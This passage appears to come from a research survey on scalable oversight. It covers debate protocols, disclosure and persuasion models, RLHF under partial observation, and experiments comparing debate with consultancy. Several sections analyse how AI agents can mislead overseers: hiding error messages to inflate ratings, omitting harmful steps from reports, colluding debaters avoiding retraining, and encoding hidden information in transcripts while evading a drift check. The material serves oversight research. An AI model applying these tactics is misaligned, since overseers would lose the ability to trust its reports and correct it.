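Finally, the guarantees become weaker, and an honest debater may lose up to one debate in three. The judge can reduce her chance of error to about 4% by repeating the debate 25 times and going with the majority. Repetition doesn't help in the matching game, where honest play wins exactly half of the time. Feigenbaum and colleagues also define a version in which true claims win with probability at least 1/2 and false ones with probability below 1/2, however small the gap. In practice, a judge could not tell 50% from 49.9999% by repeating the debate.

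### Questioning a copy that has missed the discussion

Some protocols hide information from a debater on purpose. In cross-examination, a debater questions a copy of the opponent that hasn't seen the later discussion. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how they adopted cross-examination to counter ambiguous claims during experiments with human debaters at OpenAI in 2019.

In one of their examples, Alice says that there are five primes up to 10, although there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She counts three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If Bob disputes the second count, she can say that she meant to include 5, which gives 5 and 7. If he objects that she has counted 5 twice, she can say that she meant to exclude it.

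With cross-examination, Bob can ask a copy of Alice what "between" means before he decides what to dispute. The copy can't tell which meaning will help Alice. If the copy's definition excludes 5, Bob disputes the count of two, and if it includes 5, he disputes the sum. If several copies give different answers, he can show the judge the contradiction.

Barnes and colleagues propose rules that limit a question and its answer to 200 characters each. Bob can ask roughly ten times and choose which answer to show the judge, so she doesn't spend time on the others. If Alice's copies give a certain answer at least half the time, Bob has a better than 99.9% chance of getting it at least once in ten attempts.

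But a dishonest Bob can use the same rule against an honest Alice. If he questions ten of her copies and each has a 5% chance of giving a careless answer, he will get at least one careless answer about 40% of the time. The judge could ask to see all ten answers, but she would then have more to read.

In a more formal version, Alice makes a claim about a computation whose intermediate states are too large to write down in a debate. Bob can ask copies of her about single bits of these states. The copies don't know which part of the computation is in dispute, so they have to answer as if from a fixed record, and Bob can search that record for an incorrect step. Barnes and colleagues say this lets debate solve problems in NEXP instead of only PSPACE. Feigenbaum and colleagues found that games in which Alice forgets and Bob remembers also correspond to NEXP.

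This argument assumes that Bob can predict how Alice's copies will answer. Barnes and colleagues justify this by treating both debaters as copies of the same model with the same knowledge. Cross-examination is therefore much less useful when only Alice has opened a file. Her copies have all read it too, so they can agree on a false account of what it contains, and Bob can only expose accounts that are inconsistent.

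An earlier version of a language model is easy to question, because the software can cut off the transcript at the relevant statement and run the model again. For human debaters, Barnes and colleagues suggest teams of two. One member leaves the room and later answers the question using only the notes from before the disputed part. The opposing team wins if it can tell this answer from the other member's. They had not tested this version.

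Barnes and colleagues also suspect that cross-examination leaves the game without an equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies that neither side would want to change. A debater benefits from being unpredictable to the opponent but has to agree with its own copies. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of each other and teammates lose if they make different moves. If the teammates always play rock, their opponents can predict it and play paper. If they choose at random, they make the same move only a third of the time. Training on such a game might never converge.

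### Simultaneous turns and shared activations

Barnes and colleagues also had both debaters write at the same time. In each round, both wrote an argument and then objections to the other's argument. They wanted to remove any advantage from speaking first or last, and to let both sides present their own case. In their experience, honest debaters did worse when the dishonest debater had already framed the discussion and they could only attack its argument.

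When debaters write simultaneously, neither sees the other's statement until the turn ends. Bob can't copy Alice's number during that turn, but he can usually respond to it in the next one. In the last round, neither side can answer the other's objections, because the debate ends once both have written them.

The opposite approach is to give Bob more information about Alice, such as her activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a text. If Bob could read these, he might see which number she had chosen in the matching game, or which step of the log she knew to be false. This would bring real debaters closer to meeting the assumption that each knows everything the other knows.

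Bob would need to be able to interpret Alice's activations, and they couldn't reveal a choice she hasn't made yet. If she draws her number at random after he has looked, he still wins only half the time. If each debater could see the other's activations, a dishonest Alice would also see which objections Bob was preparing. The overseer could give access only to the critic, but the critic may be the dishonest one.

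### Two AI systems in separate rooms

Another way to use hidden information is to question two AI systems separately, as police do with suspects. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) compares such a protocol with debate and with a judge questioning a single system. When questioned separately, both systems try to get the judge to accept the same answer. They can agree on a strategy beforehand but can't see each other's conversation with the judge. With ideal players, this protocol can solve the problems in NEXP, while the other two are limited to PSPACE.

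Hammond and Adam-Day tested the protocols on programming problems. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, had to decide whether a program was correct, given a 50% chance that it contained a subtle bug. GPT-4o played the AI systems that argued with the judge. The researchers trained all the models over eight rounds, each time using the conversations in which a model had received a reward.

The judges that questioned AI systems in separate channels were about 11% more accurate than a judge trained to work alone. Judges that questioned a single AI system improved by about the same amount, so separating the channels made little difference to average accuracy. It did help with the hardest cases, as the judges with separate channels had the smallest share of problems that they got wrong in all ten attempts.

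Debate did less well, mainly because the judge rejected too many correct programs. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest that arguing that a program has one bug is easier than arguing that it has none. In a second training method, they replaced some of the judge's verdicts with the correct answers. Debate then did particularly well on the measure of problems the judge always got wrong.

In a simpler task, small neural networks had to decide whether two graphs had the same structure. Only the judge with a single AI system improved. An easy method for this task is for the judge to pick a point in one graph and ask for the matching point in the other, but this was harder to learn with two AI systems. In the programming task, the judge and the AI systems could all read the whole program, so the experiment tested the effect of separating the conversations but not of hiding the evidence.

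## What happens when the overseen system decides what the overseer sees?

When a coding agent finishes its work on the billing software, it writes a closing message for the engineer. If a tool checks every quotation in the message against the log, the agent can't invent evidence, but it can still leave out the step in which it copied the customer table. How much the engineer can learn from the message depends on what she knows about the agent's choices. Economists studied this problem long before coding agents existed.

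### Silence as bad news

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, describes a salesman who can reveal or conceal each piece of data he has about his product but can't misreport any, for example because the buyer can test the product. Milgrom proves that if the buyer acts on what she learns and takes the salesman's motives into account, he ends up revealing everything that matters to her decision.

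Suppose an agent runs a security scan that gives its code a score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. If the agent kept quiet about all scores below 50, the engineer would take silence to mean a score of about 25. An agent with a score of 40 would then do better by reporting it. Once agents report every score above 25, the engineer takes silence to mean about 12, so an agent with a score of 20 should report it too. This continues until only an agent with a score of zero has nothing to gain by reporting. Economists call this unravelling.

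It works only if the reader can tell that the sender is withholding something. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." If the engineer doesn't know whether the agent ran a scan, the agent may be silent because it has no result to report. If agents run the scan only half the time, they can hide every score below about 41, because the engineer's best estimate when an agent is silent is also about 41. That estimate averages the unscanned code, which would score 50 on average, with the hidden bad results. She could prevent this by making the scan compulsory, or by having the surrounding software record whether it took place.

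Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the data. In one equilibrium, the salesman shows the most favourable items, and the buyer concludes that the rest are no better than the worst item she has seen. Her conclusion is correct but may be of little use. An agent that selects fifty of the 5,000 steps in the billing log can find fifty harmless ones whether or not it copied customer data, so the engineer can't tell from them whether it did. Fifty random steps would give her a 1% chance of finding a single harmful step.

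### Evidence designed to persuade

The salesman chooses what to reveal from data that already exist. A sender can also influence the reader by choosing which evidence to produce. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) describes a prosecutor who decides which witnesses to question and which forensic tests to order. The law requires him to report the full result. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

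Without any evidence, she would acquit everyone. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor, who wants as many convictions as possible, does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and also three in seven innocent ones. For 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Incriminating result | Exonerating result |
|---|---|---|
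| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

After an incriminating result, the defendant is guilty with a probability of exactly one half, so the judge convicts. Out of 100 defendants, she convicts 60, although she knows that only 30 are guilty. She knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and updates her beliefs correctly, but she reaches the right verdict in 70 cases, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence.

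A coding agent that writes the tests for its own changes has similar power. If 30% of its changes are sound, it could write tests that all the sound changes and three in seven of the faulty ones pass. The engineer would approve 60% of the changes, and half of those would be faulty, even though every test result was genuine.

The judge gets better evidence if she is harder to persuade. Suppose she considers a wrongful conviction nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so she convicts only if guilt is at least 90% likely. The prosecutor can then obtain only about 33 convictions, of which about three are of innocent people. The engineer could also choose the tests herself or have someone else choose them. The Alignment Project's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* lists as an open problem whether an overseer who knows that an AI system wants to mislead her could get more information from it,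 for example by limiting the form of its messages. It also notes that, unlike in most economic models, the overseer can change the AI system's goals through training.

### An opponent who can fill the gaps

An obvious remedy in the prosecutor's case is to add a defence lawyer. If the lawyer could order a conclusive test, he would clear every innocent defendant, and the conviction rate would fall back to 30%.

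*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when competition of this kind brings out all the relevant information. A sophisticated reader who knows which facts matter and what the sender wants may not need competition, because she can draw the right conclusion from silence. For a less sophisticated or less well-informed reader, competition isn't always enough, but it can be if the senders' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the condition as requiring that, whatever the truth is, at least one sender wants it known.

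A debate about the billing log can meet this condition if the engineer knows that the attacker has read the log. The attacker has an incentive to show her any step that copied customer data, so she can treat a failure to show one as evidence for the defender.

The condition also fails when both debaters want to keep the same fact hidden. Suppose they are copies of the same model, and one step in the log reveals a flaw that would lead the developer to retrain it. If both would rather avoid retraining, neither will point to that step unless doing so helps it win the debate.

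### Training on feedback from a partial view

The sender in these models plans what to show, but an AI system can learn to select evidence in its own favour without planning to, if developers train it on the judgements of people who see only part of what it does. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method in which people compare pairs of outputs and training makes the preferred kind more likely.

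In their model, the agent sees everything, and a run of the agent is a sequence of states s. The human sees only an observation O(s), such as a log. From an observation o, she forms a belief B(s′ | o), which is the probability she gives to each run s′ that might have produced it. Let G(s) be the value of a run to her if she knew everything about it. The value she expects after seeing the log is then:

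G_obs(s) = the sum over all runs s′ of B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

When the overseer compares two logs, she usually prefers the one with the higher expected value, and she does so more reliably when the difference is larger. The standard training method assumes that she saw the whole run, so it learns G_obs instead of G. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Its true value J(π) is the average of G over the runs it produces, and its apparent value J_obs(π) is the average of G_obs over those runs. Training therefore selects the policy with the highest J_obs, even if another has a higher J.

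In an experiment that OpenAI described in 2017, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recounts that evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball, and gave positive feedback. The paper also cites later work by Wen and others, in which language models led people with limited time or expertise to overrate the models' answers and programs.

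### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The human can make two kinds of error about a run. Her overestimation error E⁺ is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and her underestimation error E⁻ is the amount by which it falls short. At least one of them is zero for any given run. Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors to define two failures relative to a reference policy, which in their main theorem is a truly optimal one:

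- A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher J_obs than the reference policy. It looks better partly because the human overrates it more.
- A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error but also a lower J. It gives the human a more accurate impression of its good work, at a cost that isn't worth paying.

Overjustification has been compared to a doctoral student spending all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser on last week's work. The adviser learns more about that work, but no time is left to plan the next steps.

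The theorem applies when each state always produces the same observation. Suppose that training selects a policy that isn't truly optimal, and that the truly optimal policy doesn't have the highest J_obs. Then the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

For every policy, J_obs equals J plus the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. The selected policy has a higher J_obs than the optimal policy but a lower J, so the human must overestimate the selected policy more, underestimate it less, or both.

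### An agent that can hide its error messages

In one example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The human sees only the log. Installing the drivers earns 1 point, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. The human dislikes this, so a hidden failure subtracts 6 points instead of 5.

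If only the drivers appear in the log, the agent may have stopped there, or it may have tried to install CUDA and hidden the failure. Suppose the human considers these equally likely. Stopping has a true value of 1 and a hidden failure has a true value of −5, so she values the run at −2. If the log shows a failed installation, she values the run at −4. She therefore rates a hidden failure above a visible one, although the hidden failure is worse.

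What the agent learns depends on how likely the installation is to succeed and how suspicious the human is:

| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True value J, 50% chance of success | J_obs, 50% suspicion | True value J, 10% chance of success | J_obs, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | **1** | −4.4 |
| Installs CUDA with normal logging | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
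| Installs CUDA and suppresses errors | 3 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When installation has a 50% chance of success, the best policy is to install CUDA with normal logging, but training selects the policy that hides errors from the log. The human overestimates that policy's value by 1.5 points on average, which is deceptive inflation. If she assigned a probability above five sixths to a hidden failure whenever CUDA was missing from the log, the agent would learn to log normally. Milgrom's sceptical buyer similarly removes the seller's incentive to conceal information.

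However, suspicion can also do harm. When the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after the drivers. But a very suspicious human would probably take this for a hidden failure, so the agent learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, just to show her what happened, which is called overjustification. Milgrom's salesman doesn't have this problem because he can prove how good his product is at no cost, whereas an agent that stops can't prove that it didn't try.

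Lang and colleagues show that the gap between J_obs and J disappears if the human knows the agent's exact policy and reasons perfectly about its consequences. If she knew that the agent always attempts the installation and suppresses errors, she would treat a missing message as a failure. In practice, people rarely know a policy this well, and it changes during training. Even with this knowledge, she would be right only on average. The judge in the prosecutor example knows exactly how the prosecutor gathers evidence but still reaches the wrong verdict 30% of the time.

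### When does it help to model the human's beliefs?

If developers knew what the human believes after seeing each log, they could use those beliefs to interpret her feedback. For example, she might rate a hidden failure at −2 because she thought the agent had probably stopped. The training method could then search for values of G that explain all her choices, given her beliefs.

Sometimes several sets of values explain the overseer's choices equally well. In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Her feedback therefore reveals only an average of the two values, weighted by how likely she considers each case. Training could assign an extremely high value to success with suppressed errors and a low value to normal success, and no amount of further feedback would correct it. Lang and colleagues call what the feedback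 leaves undetermined the ambiguity. They prove that the feedback determines G, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best, exactly when there is no ambiguity.

Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated humans in four cases where standard training selected a suboptimal policy. Two were the CUDA cases in the table. In the other two, the agent could install a package called NumPy, and a successful installation left no message by default. If the human trusted the agent too much, it learned to skip the installation, and if she trusted it too little, it learned to produce long logs that she didn't want to read. Training that took her beliefs into account found the best policy in both NumPy cases and in one CUDA case. In the CUDA case with a 50% chance of success, the agent still learned to suppress errors. They attribute their success in the other CUDA case to luck, because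 the ambiguity was present there too.

Developers will never know a person's beliefs exactly, but if there is no ambiguity about her values, small errors about her beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. If there is ambiguity, a training method that uses an exact model of her beliefs can produce a worse policy than one that doesn't account for them.

People also don't assign probabilities to every possible run of a complex agent. Lang and Forré therefore represent a belief as a list of features, with a number for how strongly the human thinks each is present. The value of a run is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the human likes or dislikes it. Suppose the engineer cares about whether the agent finished the work and whether it copied customer data. She rates a log at 10 if it shows finished work and no copying, and a simulated log at −90 if it shows both,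 so copying is worth −100. A run that finished the work but secretly copied data should therefore get −90 in training, although she would have rated its log at 10.

This works because she has rated at least one case in which she believed the agent had copied data. Otherwise, her feedback would contain no information about how bad copying is. In general, Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the true features of every possible run are a weighted sum of the features she believes she sees in her observations.

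The correction applies her values to a run she misjudged, but it can't show what happened in that run, so somebody still has to know that the run secretly copied data. Lang and Forré propose to take this knowledge from the internal representations of a large AI model. These don't have to match her own concepts exactly, as long as a linear formula can translate the model's features into hers in a way that fits her beliefs about what she observes. They haven't tested the proposal, and it relies on the model representing events accurately in exactly the cases that humans misjudge.

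### Can an aligned assistant have reasons to hide something?

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) shows that a trustworthy AI system may sometimes hide things from its overseer. In an assistance game, a human and an AI assistant have exactly the same goal, but only the human knows at the start what it is. Each may see things that the other doesn't. The assistant interferes with the human's observations when it takes an action that tells her less than another action with the same effects and the same immediate reward would have.

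An assistant that shares the human's goals often has reason to be open with her. In one example, an assistant installs CUDA on a remote machine where logging is off, and the installation succeeds half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment that gains 1 point if CUDA works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, she doesn't run it, because she would lose half a point on average. With a log, she runs it only after a successful installation and gains half a point on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging on and reveals its failures, unlike the agent that learned to suppress errors.

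But suppose the human asks for a list of ten CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which of them are compatible with her other software. It can't send her a message, but it can remove entries from the list. Its best option is to remove the incompatible versions, so that she picks one that works. In every optimal pair of policies for this game, the assistant hides some of the list.

Whether this counts as interference depends on what the human knows. She learns less from the shorter list than from the full one if she has no idea why entries are missing, but she learns something new if she knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for a whole policy, based on what a human who knows that policy can infer. They prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant doesn't interfere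 in this sense. The idea behind the proof is that if a more informative policy exists, the assistant can switch to it, and the human can ignore whatever she doesn't need.

If communication takes no time or effort, the assistant never has to hide anything to share what it knows. It could show all ten versions and mark the incompatible ones. Emmons and colleagues caution that people need time to read, and that humans and AI systems may misunderstand each other.

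An assistant may also hide information to find out what the human wants. In another example, the human chooses between two computers, and the assistant wants to know whether she prefers machines built for graphics processors. If both are ordinary machines, her choice doesn't reveal this, but the assistant can find out by making one look like a graphics machine. This incentive disappears if she can tell the assistant her preferences.

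Human error is another reason. Suppose one of two command options is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7 points, with equal probability. A long manual says which option is better and how much it is worth, while a short summary says only which is better. In Emmons and colleagues' model, people make more mistakes when less seems to be at stake. With the manual, the human picks the worthless option about 13% of the time, mostly when the better one is worth only 1 point. With the summary, she expects the better option to be worth 4 points on average and picks the wrong one only 2% of the time. Her average gain rises from 3.86 to 3.93 points.

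These examples assume that the assistant shares the human's goals, but an overseer is usually trying to find out whether it does. An engineer who sees seven versions can't tell whether the assistant removed three because they were incompatible or for a reason of its own. Requiring the assistant to always leave the original list accessible would take little effort and let her check.

### When the verdict is right but the choice of evidence steers the judge

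Even when the judge in a debate reaches the right verdict, the debaters usually have some freedom over which true statements to make. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study how a debater could use this freedom. Their framework, strategic interactive oversight, gives each AI system two objectives. The task objective Φ is what the protocol rewards, such as winning the debate. The latent objective Ψ is any other effect the system chooses its messages to produce. The system maximises Φ + λΨ, where λ is the weight on the latent objective, while keeping its task performance above a set level.

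Suppose Alice argues that a bridge is unsafe, Bob argues that it is safe, and Alice is right. She can win with many different selections of true evidence. If she also wants the judge to blame poor maintenance, she can choose evidence that suggests it. Bob may not object, because blaming maintenance doesn't affect who wins. The argument for competing senders fails here because neither debater gains by telling the judge that the selection is slanted.

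A correct answer can carry information in the same way. In another example, a program has to find any marked entry in a long list, and one half of the list contains three times as many marked entries as the other. If the program searches at random, a person who sees only the entry it returns can guess that it came from the fuller half and be right three times in four. A program that knew which half was fuller could reveal it by always returning an entry from that half, and the result would still be correct.

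Holland and colleagues then analyse the debate protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in which Alice states the probability of each next step of a computation and Bob can dispute it. Alice wants the record to reveal whether a hidden statement is true. She raises every probability by a small amount Δ if the statement is true and lowers every probability by Δ if it is false. Bob can only estimate the correct probabilities, so he has to tolerate small differences between Alice's numbers and his own.

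The allowed difference depends on d, which is 150 times the constant K that measures how sensitive the computation is to small errors. For K = 1, Holland and colleagues prove three results:

- If Δ is below 1/(16d), or about 0.04 percentage points, Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the chance that the computation itself accepts the claim.
- If Δ is well above Bob's tolerance of 1/(2d), or about 0.33 percentage points, her chance of winning falls to about 1% or less.
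- The information in the record about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where T is the number of rounds, until most of the fact is out.

The last result assumes that no step is nearly certain. It resembles detecting a slightly biased coin. One flip gives almost no evidence of the bias, but over many flips the bias adds up while the random variation partly cancels out. At a shift of 1/2,400, Δ²T reaches 1 after 5.76 million rounds. The measure includes all the information in the record, whether or not the judge could decode it.

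These are proofs about a mathematical model, and Holland and colleagues didn't test them on AI systems. In that model, a debater can only make tiny changes to numbers that the opponent can check, but debaters who use ordinary language have much more freedom. If Alice can choose between two equally convincing true statements in each round, she can send one bit per round to anyone who knows her code, without affecting her chance of winning.

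As a remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge a persistent drift as well as a single error. He can claim that Alice's probabilities have been too high or too low on average over the last W rounds, and the judge then checks all of those rounds. If Alice doesn't shift her probabilities, she still wins a true claim with probability at least 3/5. If she shifts them by at least 1/(d√W), she wins with probability at most 1/150. A window of 256 rounds is enough to catch a shift of 1/(16d), the size that Bob couldn't challenge before.

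The judge already needs tens of millions of samples to check one disputed step. Checking all 256 rounds as carefully would take billions.

Alice can also avoid this check. She could raise the probabilities in even rounds and lower them in odd rounds if the hidden fact is true, and do the reverse if it is false. Her average deviation over the window would be close to zero, but a reader who knows the pattern could learn just as much from the record. Holland and colleagues say that their guarantee covers only the strategy they studied and doesn't make the transcript confidential. The check also requires a correct probability to compare with each of Alice's statements. The bridge debate has no such standard for how often an honest debater would mention maintenance.

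## How well do judges do in experiments when the evidence is hidden from them?

To test debate, researchers need debaters who are better informed or more capable than the judge. They also need to know the right answers to score the judge. In 2018, Irving and colleagues met both needs by using a difference in knowledge in place of a difference in ability. The debaters see a whole text or image, and the judge sees only what they reveal. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, explains the design with short stories. A judge who hasn't read the story represents the non-expert, and someone who has read it represents the expert. If debate brings the judge close to the expert's accuracy, it might also help people oversee systems that know more than any human expert.

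Most of these studies compare debate to consultancy, to a judge who answers alone, or to both. The consultant usually has to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

The judge in OpenAI's pixel game was a small neural network. Irving and colleagues trained it to recognise digits from a few random pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. In the debates, one player had to be honest and the other to lie. Each named a digit before the first pixel was revealed, and the winner was the player whose digit the judge rated more likely at the end. The honest player beat all nine possible lies about an image, each in a separate game, for 88.9% of the images with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

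These results depend on the liar naming a digit before anyone reveals a pixel. In another version, the liar didn't have to name one. The judge chose from all ten digits at the end, and the liar won if the choice was wrong.

| Pixels | Who moves first | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest wins, liar names no digit | Honest wins, liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest player | 48.2% | 51.0% | 83.8% |
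| 4 | Liar | 48.2% | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 6 | Honest player | 59.4% | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 59.4% | 81.5% | 90.4% |

If the image shows a 4 and the liar has committed to claiming it is a 9, the honest player only needs pixels that distinguish a 4 from a 9. If the liar doesn't have to commit, it can change its claim during the game, and the honest player has to rule out nine digits with only two or three pixels of its own. Without the commitment, an honest player who moves first in a game with four pixels in total does hardly better than random pixel selection.

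Most of the successful lies were about 8s and 9s. For example, it was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8. The players could reveal only pixels in the written strokes, so the honest player couldn't point to an empty spot where an 8 would have a line. The engineer with the billing log would have a similar problem if her debaters could quote only existing entries and the dispute was about a missing one.

Irving and colleagues didn't test how well a single player would do. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* compares debate with a single player, called a consultant, in a game where the judge sees four of an image's 36 cells. When the judge had trained only on random cells, a consultant that searched harder for persuasive cells gave fewer correct answers. Its accuracy fell by 3 to 23 percentage points across six sets of images. Debate mostly prevented this decline, but it was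 at most 2.9 points more accurate than averaging the judge's opinions over all possible selections of four cells.

Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared once the judge had trained on the kind of evidence that each protocol produces. On handwritten digits, a judge who also knew what the players claimed was right 94.4% of the time with a consultant and at most 94.1% with debaters. Part of debate's benefit without that training may therefore have come from protecting a judge who didn't know that someone had selected the evidence.

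The same experiments found a case in which early commitment made the judge less accurate. The second debater could name any digit, including the one the first had just named. It often named the same digit, and then neither debater had any reason to reveal informative cells. A judge who saw only the cells was right 58% of the time, slightly less than with random cells. When the second debater named its digit after all the cells were visible, the judge's accuracy rose to 88%. The debaters couldn't name the same digit in the 2018 game, where the liar had to name a wrong one.

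### Stories that the judge hasn't read

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used text instead of images and people instead of programs. The debates were about difficult questions on science-fiction stories, and each question had one right and one wrong answer. Most of the debaters and judges came from New York University's debate team. Earlier studies with similar questions had found no benefit from debates of one or two turns, but here the judge could ask questions and decide when to stop, with a small points penalty for each extra round.

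A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, of which 250 could be quotations that the software certified as verbatim. A consultant could write and quote twice as much, so the judge received the same amount of text per round in both protocols.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. On average, they saw 3.5% of the story in debates and 5.8% in consultancies. Michael and colleagues suggest that a consultant has to quote a lot because nobody else vouches for its claims, whereas in a debate a claim gains credibility if the opponent can't refute it.

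Dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies the judge got wrong, the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal the decisive passage. The quotations were all genuine, but as in the models of persuasion, the person choosing them wanted a particular verdict. In the debates the judge got wrong, the most common problem was that the honest debater overlooked useful evidence, which happened in 46% of them. A quarter of these debates ended after one round, before either side could answer the other.

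When GPT-4 did the arguing, the difference disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at misleading judges, who were more accurate when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than the right one (74%).

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from language models on the same kind of question. Their debaters, based on GPT-4-Turbo, produced 16 versions of each argument and submitted the one that another model rated most persuasive. A tool marked each quotation as verified or unverified, and judges had instructions to trust only the verified ones. Each debate had three rounds and the same 900-word limit as a consultancy.

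The table shows how often judges were right in the two studies:

| Who argues | Who judges | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 | People | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A language model that could read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between a model judge that guesses and one that has read the story. Accuracy was low for consultancy with a model judge because, according to Michael, that judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, whichever answer the consultant defended.

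Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were. Judges' accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive, but fell as consultants did. Michael reports that the debate result held in later work with a judge trained to give better-calibrated verdicts.

### How much of the benefit comes from the quotations?

Khan and colleagues ran debates and consultancies with only arguments, with only quotations, and with both. The judge did worst with arguments alone and best with quotations alone. Adding arguments to the quotations made the judge less accurate because it helped the liar more than the honest side. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiments because people normally use language models that way.

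This fits the theory's requirement that revealed evidence be genuine. Language models sometimes treated quotations as genuine even when the tool had marked them as unverified.

More discussion didn't help either. Model judges did best after one or two rounds, and weaker ones became clearly less accurate after that. Human judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than those who only read the finished debate.

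Kenton and colleagues checked whether these findings hold for other questions. They used nine tasks, with 128 questions from each, and had Gemini 1.5 Pro argue before four language models acting as judges. Three tasks had an article that only the debaters could read and quote. On these tasks, judges reached more correct verdicts with debate than with consultancy, and all except the weakest, Gemma 7B, also did better with debate than alone. But every judge did best when it could read the article itself.

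In the other six tasks, the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate still beat consultancy on questions about maths, logic and general knowledge, but it was hardly better than letting the judge answer alone. With debate, GPT-3.5 did slightly better, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference, and Gemma did worse, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself. Much of debate's advantage on the hidden articles therefore seems to come from giving the judge text it couldn't otherwise see.

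### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

Consultancy is a weak baseline for debate when the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half of the time. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that comparing the two amounts to asking whether it is better to hear both sides every time or to hear only the wrong side half of the time.

When Kenton and colleagues let the consultant choose its answer in the tasks with hidden articles, it chose correctly 88% of the time. Judges mostly agreed with it, even when it was wrong, but they were still right more often than in debates where one side could choose its answer. In those debates, judges were better at noticing wrong answers, but they also rejected more correct ones.

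The judge's accuracy can therefore look good even if she checks nothing. In a trial by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues using maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to defend the right answer more than 90% of the time. A judge who believed every word would have been more than 90% accurate, but would have given the model no reason to stay honest.

They propose measuring how much a protocol rewards honesty, with a score called the agent score difference:

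ASD = log p_true − log p_false

Here p_true is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after an AI system has argued for it, and p_false is the probability that she gives the false answer after the system has argued for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is about 0.29. A judge who believes everything gives both answers with probability 1, so her score is zero. A negative score means the system is more likely to convince the judge when it argues for the false answer than when it argues for the true one.

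In a demonstration with 100 primary-school maths problems, the judge was GPT-4o-mini, and some of the AI systems had a calculator that the judge lacked. Debate had the highest score. Consultancy scored lower than the judge answering alone. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think the conversation with the consultant made this judge easier to manipulate. A hundred easy problems and one judge are too little evidence to rank the protocols in general, but this way of scoring them doesn't require an assumption about how often a consultant would lie.

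### A second opinion, and a judge who checks it

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) never force a model to lie. A strong model proposes a solution and argues for it, a critic says whether it agrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the comparison without a critic, the judge hears only the proposer. The judge can read the problem and the proposed solution in both cases, so nothing is hidden. The study therefore helps separate the effect of giving a judge evidence from the effect of helping the judge evaluate it.

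The study used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must work out the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. It scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct solutions and wrong ones, so a judge who approves everything scores badly.

They also read judges' explanations and recorded how often a judge had worked something out for itself before reaching a correct verdict. The last three columns of the table show this share:

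| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from the critic, in points | Checking without critic | Checking in full debate | Checking with critic's opening only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% | 97% |
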